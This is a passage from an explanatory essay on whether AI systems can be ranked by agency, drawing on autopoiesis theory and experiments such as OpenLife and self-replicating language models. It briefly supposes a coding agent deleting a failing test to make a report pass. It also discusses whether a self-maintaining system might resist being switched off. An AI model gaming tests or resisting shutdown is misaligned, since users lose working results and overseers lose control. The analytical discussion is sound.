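They illustrate the difference with CLARA, an assistant that phones patients to check for problems after surgery. The first version follows a script. The fourth is a team of language-model agents that can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. Between the two versions, breadth rises from 1 to 4 and depth from 2 to 5, but independence from oversight falls from 2 to 1 because clinicians have to review the new actions as well as the conversation. So the agentic version does not score higher on every dimension, although most people would call it more advanced.

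Sixteen researchers and practitioners tested INSYTE, half of them from healthcare. Each used an online worksheet to score a system from their own field, such as a robotaxi or a medical triage tool, then plotted the scores on a chart and answered a questionnaire. Seven people took part in the first round. Porter and colleagues then clarified the level descriptions and added examples, and nine other people took part in the second round. The share who said the process took no more than "some effort" rose from 57 to 100 per cent. Across both rounds, 15 of the 16 thought INSYTE might be useful in their work.

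This is good evidence that people can use the worksheet, but weaker evidence that the scores are meaningful, because the questionnaire did not test whether two people would give the same system the same scores. One tester was unsure whether the user of a clinical tool counted as part of the system, and some found it hard to choose between levels 2 and 3. Porter and colleagues suggest that scorers who are unsure can pick the higher level to avoid underestimating risk. That is sensible in a safety review, but it could distort a comparison between systems if only some scorers do it.

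### Older and newer lists

The idea of separating these properties is at least two decades old. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) give three conditions for calling something an agent. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, as a doorbell does. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, as a clock does. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes, as a spam filter does when it learns from complaints. These are conditions rather than scores, but they separate running unprompted from changing one's own rules, two properties that Graffius combines in a single progression.

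In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) turn these conditions and a requirement that behaviour serve some goal into a typology of eight dimensions. Each has four levels, from non-agentic to a speculative level resembling AGI. One dimension is self-improvement. A "static" system never changes after deployment, a "reactive" one makes small adjustments, an "adaptive" one improves through experience, and an "evolutionary" one may rewrite its own procedures or produce successor models. Self-modification is therefore part of only one dimension, and a high level on it doesn't indicate a system's level on the other seven.

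### Five systems and ten pairs

The example below scores each member of the series from machine learning to autopoietic AI on several dimensions. The scores are rough judgements for illustration. They use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, plus Wissuchek and Zschech's self-improvement scale, which runs from 0 to 3.

The recommender chooses videos for a large website and retrains every day on what people watched. AlphaGo Zero is the version of AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, and its scores here are for how it plays after training. The chatbot is a present-day language model with fixed weights and no tools. The coding agent uses the same model in a fixed scaffold, with its memory file switched off. The self-editing agent is a research prototype that solves programming exercises in a sealed test environment and rewrites its own prompts and tools between attempts.

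| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-editing agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only three of the ten pairs can be ranked. The coding agent ranks above both the chatbot and AlphaGo Zero, and the self-editing agent ranks above AlphaGo Zero. The other seven pairs have no order:

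- The recommender has no order with any of the other four. It is ahead of them all on autonomy, because it runs all day without approval, and behind them all on goal complexity, because it pursues one simple target.
- AlphaGo Zero is ahead of the chatbot on autonomy and behind on generality.
- The self-editing agent is ahead of both the chatbot and the coding agent on self-improvement and behind both on generality.

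The series would put the recommender and AlphaGo Zero first, under machine learning, then the chatbot, the coding agent and the self-editing agent. The step from chatbot to coding agent is the only one between neighbouring categories where the earlier system isn't ahead on any dimension. Even that depends on how the company sets up the agent. If the company restricted it to one code base, its generality might fall to 2, and the chatbot would then be ahead on generality.

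The ranking also depends on which dimensions are included. Without the self-improvement column, the self-editing agent would rank below the coding agent, the reverse of their order in the series. Adding a dimension can make two ranked systems impossible to rank, but it can't do the opposite. An author who wants to show that AI systems can't be ranked could therefore succeed just by adding dimensions, so each one needs a justification.

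A higher profile also doesn't mean better performance at every task. The coding agent rates at least as high as AlphaGo Zero on all five dimensions, but that's no reason to expect it to win at Go. The dimensions mostly describe what kind of job a system can take on and how freely it works. Comparing capability would also require scores on actual tasks, such as the comparisons to skilled adults that Morris and colleagues use.

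### How often two profiles can be ranked

A simple calculation shows how quickly rankings disappear as dimensions multiply. It is an illustration, and real systems do not meet its assumptions. Suppose two systems get random scores on d dimensions, the scores are independent, and they are continuous, so ties never occur. On any one dimension, the first system has a 1/2 chance of being ahead. Its chance of being ahead on all d dimensions is (1/2)ᵈ, and the second system has the same chance. The chance that the pair can be ranked is the sum of the two:

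2 × (1/2)ᵈ = 2¹⁻ᵈ

The chance is 1 with one dimension, 1/8 with four and 1/128 with eight.

INSYTE uses six whole-number levels, so ties do occur, and they make rankings easier. If all six levels are equally likely, two systems tie on a dimension 1/6 of the time, and the first is at least as high as the second 7/12 of the time. For eight dimensions, the chance that one of the two is at least as high throughout is

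2 × (7/12)⁸ − (1/6)⁸ ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 per cent. The subtraction is there because the first term counts identical profiles twice. The same calculation for four dimensions gives about 23 per cent.

Published scores allow many more pairs of systems to be ranked than random scores do. Porter and colleagues score 11 systems in their appendix: three driving components, four versions of CLARA and four versions of a robot that inspects solar farms. Of the 55 possible pairs, 15 (27 per cent) can be ranked, ten times the share for random scores. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score, half the pairs can be ranked.

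Part of the reason is that later versions of a product usually build on earlier ones. For example, all six pairs of solar robots can be ranked. But even without pairs from the same product line, 7 of the remaining 40 (about 18 per cent) can be ranked. A single improvement also often raises several scores at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to increase both autonomy and goal complexity, and models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others.

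Some scores move in opposite directions. The three driving components handle emergency braking, highway overtaking and intersection crossing. In that order, their depth rises from 2 to 4 to 5, while their independence from intervention falls from 3 to 2 to 1. People supervise the systems with harder jobs more closely, so none of the three can be ranked above another overall.

So the dimensions are not statistically independent, but one can still change while the others stay the same, which is the kind of independence that matters for classification. Doctors record height and weight separately even though taller people tend to weigh more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on how people assign blame to AI, varies an AI's autonomy across scenarios while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed.

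If scores on the different dimensions rose together closely enough, an average would lose little information, and critics of profiles could fairly call the separate scores unnecessary. The average might then be good enough for a rough forecast. It would work worst for systems like the recommender, which combines high autonomy with a simple goal, and a safety reviewer would need to know about that combination.

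### Who decides the scores

Subjective scoring is a more serious problem, and Wissuchek and Zschech admit that their method involves it. For example, they rate Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites, as "adaptive" because it corrected its mistakes during a session, although only its developers could update the model. Such corrections change the agent's working state, X, but not its weights or scaffold, so another scorer could reasonably have rated Operator "reactive", one level lower.

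Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to score. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts the four dimensions of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) also uses four, but replaces efficacy and generality with environmental complexity and adaptability. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets minimum requirements for an agent, then places systems that meet them along five dimensions.

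Measurement could settle some of these disputes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring efficacy by "empowerment", a score from 0 to 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it senses later. They suggest measuring goal complexity by how long people take to do the tasks that the system can reliably complete. They acknowledge that researchers still have to choose and validate such measures.

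*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) offers a working measure of autonomy, the most complex task that an agent completes from start to finish above a chosen success rate, where complexity is mainly the number of distinct steps. Two people could check such a score and agree on it. But it measures something close to capability, and would be the same for an agent that works unsupervised and an identical one that a company allows to act only with approval. The measure gains objectivity by tying autonomy to capability, two properties that the profile was supposed to keep separate.

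### Too many combinations for a rule

Eight dimensions with six levels each allow 6⁸, or 1,679,616, different profiles. No regulator could write a rule for each one, and a manager might reasonably prefer a scale of five levels because it is easier to present.

But a rule can use only the one or two scores that matter for a particular danger, instead of the whole profile. Porter and colleagues observe that when a system performs very deep tasks, even an expert is unlikely to keep up with checking its work in real time. A hospital could therefore refuse to rely on live human checking for any system above a certain depth, whatever its other scores. One of their testers pointed out that a rigidly specified system and a fast-changing environment are a bad combination.

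Adding scores together is riskier. Wissuchek and Zschech reduce their eight dimensions to two totals, one for how a system thinks and one for how it acts in its surroundings. Operator gets 8 and 6, while Copilot Agents, Microsoft's tools for automating office tasks, get 5 and 6, so Operator ranks higher on the totals. On the eight separate scores, neither ranks above the other, because Copilot Agents kept information between sessions and Operator did not. A buyer who needed an assistant that remembers last week's work would make the wrong choice if they relied on the totals.

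## The view that autopoiesis is a kind of organisation, not a level of capability

The biologists who coined the word "autopoietic" wanted to say what makes something alive, not to rank anything, and their answer applies to a bacterium as fully as it does to a person. Graffius, however, puts the word at the top of a scale, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

### What Maturana and Varela meant

Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific definitions of life list either the materials that living things contain or their typical features, such as growth and reproduction. Maturana and Varela looked instead at how the parts of a living thing depend on one another.

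Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the English edition of their 1972 work, distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is, and the structure is the actual parts and relations in one example. A wooden clock and a brass clock can share an organisation while differing in structure. An autopoietic system is one whose organisation is a network of processes that produce components, where the components do two things:

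1. Through their interactions, they continuously regenerate the network that produced them.
2. They make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist, by determining where the network begins and ends.

In a living cell, enzymes drive the reactions that make more enzymes and the molecules of the cell's membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue. If it bursts, the contents drift apart, and the reactions that would have repaired it stop.

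Biologists call this mutual dependence operational closure. In *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, Sarti and Citti (2026) describe a system as closed when each part that controls the chemistry, such as an enzyme or a membrane, is regenerated by processes that depend on the other parts. Hofmeyr applies the idea to a cell whose enzymes, internal fluid and membrane transporters all help to produce one another. A cell that is closed in this sense still takes in food and expels waste, but it makes its own working parts.

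Maturana and Varela contrast this with a car. A factory makes the car's pistons, and driving the car doesn't make more. They call such a machine allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) also classifies the ribosome, the cell's protein-building machinery, as allopoietic. Ribosomes make some of the proteins that ribosomes contain, but each ribosome as a whole comes from processes other than its own operation.

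The definition of autopoiesis deliberately excludes capability. It leaves out reproduction, because a unit has to exist before it can reproduce. A sterile mule is as autopoietic as a horse. It also leaves out usefulness, because Maturana and Varela argue that a machine's purpose is part of how people describe it, not part of its organisation.

They also call autopoietic systems "autonomous", meaning that all the changes in such a system serve to maintain its organisation, not that it acts without human direction. A laboratory mouse is autonomous in this sense even though people control nearly everything about its life, while a driverless taxi is not, even though it drives itself.

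### A cell on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Uribe built a computer model to show autopoiesis in something much simpler than a cell. Its world is a flat grid with plentiful particles of substrate (S), a few catalysts (K) and, once the catalysts start working, links (L). Three things can happen to these particles:

- **Production.** Two substrate particles next to a catalyst fuse into a link, and the catalyst survives unchanged: K + 2S → K + L.
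- **Bonding.** Neighbouring links join into chains, and a chain may close into a ring.
- **Decay.** Any link, bonded or free, may break down into substrate: L → 2S.

The particles also move at random, except for bonded links, which stay in place. Substrate can pass through a wall of bonded links, but catalysts and free links can't.

Suppose a ring of links closes around a catalyst. Substrate keeps seeping in, and the catalyst turns it into new links that can't get out. When a link in the ring decays, a free link from inside may drift into the gap and bond there. The ring therefore traps the material that repairs it, and the repairs keep it closed. The cell can persist long after its original links have gone.

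Varela, Maturana and Uribe report that a lasting cell forms only if each link has less than about a 1 per cent chance of decaying at each time step, and that a ring needs roughly ten links to enclose any space. At a 1 per cent decay rate, a ring of ten loses a link about once every ten steps, and a ring of twenty about once every five. The catalyst makes at most one link per step, and that link must then drift to the gap. Larger rings therefore develop holes faster than they can be repaired.

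If someone paused the simulation with the catalyst inside a complete ring, the system would look the same, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe would no longer call it autopoietic. Like a crystal, it would keep its form because its parts stayed in place.

The published description of the model was incomplete. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm and found significant discrepancies between it and the published results. When McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model, they found that it needed another rule, called chain-based bond inhibition, which they rediscovered only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. The rule stops two links from bonding if a chain runs next to either of them. Without it, free links inside the cell tend to bond with one another and become fixed in place, so they can't reach a gap.

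With the rule restored, cells formed spontaneously and persisted. The rebuilt model therefore supports the original idea, but the published description had lacked an essential rule for 23 years. McMullin and Varela used the episode to argue that researchers should publish their complete software along with their results.

The model also has a conceptual difficulty, because nothing in it makes the catalyst. The last step of the 1974 paper's six-step test for autopoiesis is to check whether the system's components produce all the others. The test exempts permanent parts needed to produce the rest, and the catalyst passes only because of this exemption. McMullin later doubted whether even this model was properly autopoietic, in remarks reproduced in the blog post *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002). If a model built to demonstrate autopoiesis is a doubtful case, it is not surprising that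 people disagree about software that nobody designed to be autopoietic.

### Modifying, copying, maintaining and producing oneself

When writers on AI use "autopoietic" loosely, they can run together at least four processes:

| Process | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Durably changes its own weights or scaffold | EURISKO rewriting its problem-solving rules |
| Self-replication | Makes another system like itself | A program copying its own file to a second computer |
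| Self-maintenance | Acts to keep itself running | A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger |
| Self-production | Makes the parts and the boundary of which it consists | A living cell |

Self-production involves a kind of self-maintenance, since a cell keeps replacing the parts that decay. But a robot vacuum cleaner keeps its battery charged without making any of its own parts. A program can copy itself perfectly without changing itself, and a mule keeps producing its own parts even though it does not replicate.

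People most often confuse self-production with self-modification. A Python program that edits its own source file and restarts may behave very differently, but it still runs on an interpreter that other people wrote and a processor from a factory, with electricity from the grid. If the program never edits itself again, its file stays intact on the disk, whereas a cell that stops making its parts soon falls apart.

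### Three conditions for agency

Some researchers in this tradition argue that a system needs a similar kind of organisation to be an agent at all. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions in 2009, which Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply to language models:

- **Individuality.** The system produces itself, or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
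- **Normativity.** Because the system could fail to sustain itself, some things are good or bad for it, and it regulates its behaviour accordingly.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings, instead of merely being pushed around by them.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own components and membrane. Sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are bad for it because of what it needs to keep making itself. It also changes direction itself, whereas a bacterium carried to the sugar by a current would not be acting. Barandiaran and Almendros make the same point with a hospital patient. When a nurse looks after the patient, the result meets the patient's needs, but the patient didn't bring it about.

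These conditions are much stricter than the textbook definition of an agent, which even a thermostat meets. But they are looser than autopoiesis in one respect, because the self-sustaining process need not be chemical. A person's habits can sustain one another through the actions they lead to. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has standards for her work that don't come directly from her metabolism. The conditions therefore don't rule out a machine being an agent without anything like a cell's chemistry.

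Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail on individuality and normativity, and partly fail on interactional asymmetry. A model fails on individuality because people build and maintain it, and nothing it does while running changes its weights. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the trained network and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. The model fails on normativity because its standards come from a training procedure that people designed, and it doesn't risk falling apart if it does badly. It falls short on interactional asymmetry because it does nothing until it receives a prompt. That failure is only partial, since each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next and so helps to steer what follows.

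Part of the argument about normativity has dated. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but OpenAI's Operator corrected its own mistakes. More importantly, nothing is at stake for the model. A wrong answer may be bad for the user, but it doesn't threaten the model the way poison threatens a bacterium.

They also accept that a rival theory gives a different answer. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Their conclusion therefore depends on the substantial philosophical assumption that agency begins with a system's concern for its own continuation.

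### What memory and tools change

The verdict applies most clearly to a bare model. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such a model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue a goal. They also discuss five additions that engineers use to turn models into agents: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other agents to work with. In their view, these additions strengthen interactional asymmetry but don't produce genuine agency.

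The coding agent from the web shop, for example, can choose which files to open and which tests to run, so it steers much of its interaction with the code. If a timer starts it every hour, it can work without a new request, although somebody set the timer. Its saved note that the shop stores prices in pennies also changes how it behaves later. The agent therefore affects itself through the scaffold Σ, if not the weights θ, but adding a note to the scaffold is much less than producing the whole agent.

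Normativity changes least. A failing test is bad by the standards of the person who asked for the repair, and the agent loses nothing if it leaves the bug in place. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* similarly contrasts organisms, whose goals arise from the need to preserve themselves, with machine-learned systems, whose objectives come from outside. Running the agent for a month instead of an hour doesn't change this unless its continued existence depends on what it does.

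### Whether software could be autopoietic

Someone who thinks software can be autopoietic can appeal to the original texts. Maturana and Varela say that an organisation doesn't depend on what its components are made of, and the 1974 paper extends the idea from physical space to "any space", including a simulated grid. On this reading, the computer running the grid acts as the physics of that world, so perhaps a program doesn't have to make its processor, just as a cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry.

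Others argue that materials matter. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, argues that autopoiesis allows for artificial life made by biochemistry, but not for life that exists only in software. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, emphasise that a self-producing system is intrinsically unstable, which ties it to matter that breaks down unless the system keeps working. Maturana and Varela identify life with autopoiesis in physical space, so by their account the cell on the grid could be autopoietic without being alive.

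The generous reading seems reasonable for the grid, but it does little to support calling present language-model agents autopoietic. We could treat an agent's fixed weights as the catalyst, the notes in its memory as the links, and the deletion of old notes as decay, but nothing would correspond to the membrane. The operating system and the people who configured it determine which files belong to the agent. The notes don't hold the agent together, since the model would still run if someone deleted them all.

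To come closer to autopoiesis, software would need parts that decay unless it replaces them and a boundary that those parts maintain. Nothing obviously rules this out, but a company that only wants its tasks done has little reason to build such a system, since software whose files don't decay is cheaper to run.

### Agents on a survival budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents something to lose. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Each agent had a memory, a timer that woke it at intervals, and files describing its identity and policies, which it could rewrite. The agents had no assigned task. Each call to the model cost money, and running out of money counted as death.

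At first the agents did little except respond to messages. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power, and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents then sent far more messages when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of these changes. The agents may have acted like living things simply because they were following their instructions.

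The survival budget gave a clearer result, as no agent earned enough to keep going before the $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept the agents running with a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Masumori and colleagues partly blame the internet's sign-up checks and phone verification, which are designed for human users. But they also found that a model that is good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems that would help it survive.

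The agents became more distinct from one another. The researchers converted the agents' self-directed writing into numerical representations of its content and measured how well each agent's writing formed its own cluster. The separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level, but in group conversation it stayed near zero. This is evidence of different interests and habits, which fits the looser version of individuality better than it fits self-production. Two of the agents, sami and uro, ran on the same Claude model, and neither helped make it.

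Masumori and colleagues say they claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. The budget gives the agents a kind of normativity, but the researchers wrote the rule that an empty account means death, and they kept the agents going when they couldn't pay. Bacteria didn't choose their needs either, but a starving bacterium falls apart because of how it is made, without anyone enforcing a rule. When an OpenLife agent runs out of money, its files can remain intact, so someone could restart it.

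### Language models that copy themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested a different definition of life, the capacity for Darwinian evolution. Such evolution requires that a system reproduce with heritable variation and that some variants reproduce more successfully than others.

In the simplest experiment, the inherited material is a 1,791-byte computer program. A small language model outputs the program when given a set phrase. A sealed software environment called "the box" then runs the program, which trains a new model to output the same program. The new model can then start the next cycle, and any errors it makes in reproducing the program are mutations. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the first version of the program.

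Hintze followed this replicator for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every mutation among the rest was fatal, because almost any change breaks the program. One offspring saved its trained model under the wrong file name, so the box couldn't find it. In a longer version of the text, a harmless mutation in a comment passed to the next two generations, which showed that variations could be inherited.

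Hintze then deliberately built a poor replicator, which made an exact copy of itself only about 5.5 per cent of the time, and let a population of 100 compete for computing power. After 16 generations the rate was 92 per cent. So selection can make a self-replicating language model better at replicating.

Autopoiesis doesn't make a model more capable in general. The replicators gained a useful ability only when they were selected for it. One lineage, selected for accurate and efficient copying, cut the resources needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold. It also lost its attention layer, which relates different parts of a text to one another, because it could copy its own text without that layer. Another lineage's model started out able to answer questions about 100 facts, but its answers didn't affect which offspring survived, and after 300 steps it answered only 84 correctly. When Hintze selected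 a third lineage for its score in a simple block-catching game, it reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

Copying a larger model this way takes a lot of computation and loses much of the model's ability. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, generate text to train a child model. After training on 2 billion tokens (pieces of words), the child usually reproduced the inherited program. But on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance, and making it took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. Copying the weights file instead takes little computation and preserves everything the model can do, but an exact copy has no variation for selection to act on.

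Hintze also answers the objection that such models depend on machines and code they didn't make. No organism builds itself entirely from scratch: people need certain amino acids from food, and viruses need a host cell's machinery. This is a good reply about whether a system can evolve, but a weaker defence of autopoiesis, because a cell makes its own enzymes and membrane from the materials it takes in. The replicators don't make the box that runs the program and samples each new model's output. They resemble viruses more than cells, and a virus would fail the 1974 test because its host produces its parts.

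Hintze thinks language models come close to being autopoietic, because they already write code and data that people use to train other language models. But ribosomes also help to make the parts of other ribosomes, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe still classify them as allopoietic. A new language model also needs chip factories, power stations and engineers, so existing models are only one part of the network that produces it.

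### A bacterium and a frontier model

A bacterium is autopoietic. It can find sugar and avoid some poisons, but it can't write a sentence or add two numbers on request. Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't autopoietic, helped write the code for Hintze's experiments, ran them and analysed the data. If autopoiesis were the highest stage of capability, the bacterium would rank above the model.

An artificial cell that made its own membrane and did nothing else would count as autopoietic, as the model on the grid was meant to show. A defender of the ranking could say that it applies only to machines, and that an autopoietic machine would also have all the abilities of today's models, but the definition of autopoiesis gives no reason to expect those abilities.

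It is also unclear whether making a capable system autopoietic would improve it. A machine that replaced its own worn parts could work for longer in places that engineers can't reach, but it would have to use some of its resources on itself. Early on, the first OpenLife agent used most of its daily budget waking up every few minutes at night and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. In Maturana and Varela's account, an autopoietic system subordinates every change to maintaining itself, which could conflict with doing what its owner wants.

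That conflict matters for safety because a system with a stake in its own survival might resist being switched off. Masumori and colleagues saw no agents try to escape their controls, but they point out that the agents were closely contained and that the result may not hold in other settings. A safety reviewer would need to assess self-maintenance and capability separately, because a weak system that maintains itself might be easy to stop, while a very capable system might cause serious harm without any stake in surviving.

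Graffius's "autopoietic AI" mainly combines goal-setting and self-modification. Either might make a system more capable, depending on what the system changes and how well it chooses. A program could meet his description while running on hardware it did nothing to make or repair, and Maturana and Varela would call that program allopoietic.

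## The view that agency depends on how a system is described

On one influential view, whether something is an agent depends partly on how we describe it, so two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same machine is an agent. Agency may differ in this way from autopoiesis, which Maturana and Varela treated as a fact about how a system's parts produce one another, regardless of how people find it useful to describe the system.

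### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its physical makeup. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

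Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in the chip, or by working through its code, but either would take far too long. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and so will take an undefended queen. Dennett holds that we are justified in treating the program as an agent because doing so predicts its moves well.

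We could also say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, so it will turn on the heating. That is correct, but it adds little if we already know that the switch closes below 20 degrees. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that this way of talking is most useful for machines whose workings are hard to see.

People disagree about how seriously to take descriptions of systems as having beliefs and desires. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which is harmless shorthand because nobody treats the phone as capable of effort. Interpretationists go further, holding that a system really does have beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well. Both sides can agree on which predictions succeed, and attempts to measure agency mostly build on those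 predictions.

### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four properties of an agent, adapted from the three conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros applied to language models, and argue that each property requires a separate choice.

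An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, so someone has to choose a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

To count as an agent, a system must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. To trace an action to its source, we need a causal model, and someone has to choose its variables. If the model includes only a thermostat and a heater, we may conclude that the thermostat is the source. Adding the person who set the dial may change that conclusion.

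The third property is having a goal, but every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour, because no action could be a mistake. We therefore need a principle for excluding such empty goals, such as Dennett's requirement that the description be useful.

Finally, an agent must adapt, and we have to decide which changes count as adapting. Suppose a chess program always plays the same move in the same position. It adapts every time its opponent moves if any change in output counts, but it never adapts if only a change in its rules counts.

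Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a good case that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the frame. Their stronger claim, that the choice of frame is arbitrary, is harder to accept. The weight of a car depends on whether we include the passengers, but a ferry operator has a good reason to include them. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict.

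### One coding agent, three boundaries

The choice of boundary matters a great deal for present-day agents, because they consist of parts from different suppliers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that any reported result belongs to a whole configured system,

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness (or scaffold), E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority. The coding agent that repaired a rounding error in a web shop could have at least three boundaries:

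| Boundary | Where the action starts | Where the goal comes from | What can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Outside, when the scaffold sends a prompt | Outside, in the prompt | The answer, which varies with the text |
| Model and scaffold | Outside, with the user's request, though the system then picks its own steps | Outside, in the request | The plan, which changes when a test fails |
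| Model, scaffold and user | Inside, when the user notices a problem | Inside, since the user wants a working shop | The plan and the goal, over weeks |

The case for agency is weakest in the first row and strongest in the last, although every row uses the same model. But much of the agency in the last row comes from a human, so crediting it to the software would be misleading.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as a single agent when doing so successfully predicts what the group does. They illustrate this with a common machine learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict the true reward. Neither part aims to maximise the true reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

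A user and a coding agent could work in a similar way. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test, and the user rejects the change and asks for a proper repair. The software alone would have tended to produce a clean test report, but with the user's corrections it tends toward a working shop. A prediction of next week's code should therefore take the user into account, while a prediction of what happens during the user's lunch break is better based on the model and scaffold alone.

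### Changing what the actions do

Even if agency depends on a frame, we can still ask for an objective test within that frame. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

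Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. Because of some ice, it ends up where it aimed only 75 per cent of the time, and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that was after the cheese will switch to aiming left.

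The test can also separate goals from means. The mouse should respond to a change in the ice too, but only while the mouse's position affects whether it eats. If the experimenter gave out cheese regardless of position, a mouse that cared only about cheese would stop responding to the ice.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The trained program generally fails, but the program together with its training passes.

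Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights stay fixed in use, which suggests that they fail the test for adapting. But if a developer swapped the functions of two tools and explained the swap in the prompt, a capable model would probably start using the other tool. That looks like a pass, since the test allows the system to learn of the change. A critic could reply that the explanation was just more text, and that the rule connecting text to output never changed. The two sides disagree about what counts as adapting, which is one of the choices in the frame.

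Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the right agents only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes its best available choice. When a person and a robot share a goal, as a coding agent and its user easily could, the method wrongly merges them into one agent. The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out a decision, the method may label that decision's effects as decisions.

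### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For the kinds of task in their experiments, the score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = maxᵦ E[Σ (ln πᵦ(d | s) − ln (1/n))]

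Here d is the system's decision in situation s, and n is the number of options. πᵦ(d | s) is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal would choose d. The number β (beta) sets how reliably that agent picks the better option, from choosing at random when β is zero to always choosing the best option when β is infinite. The formula adds up the advantage over guessing across all decisions, averages it over the system's actual behaviour (E) and uses the β that fits best. If the goal is unknown, researchers can also search for the one that fits best.

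Take a mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting pursuer of cheese also goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

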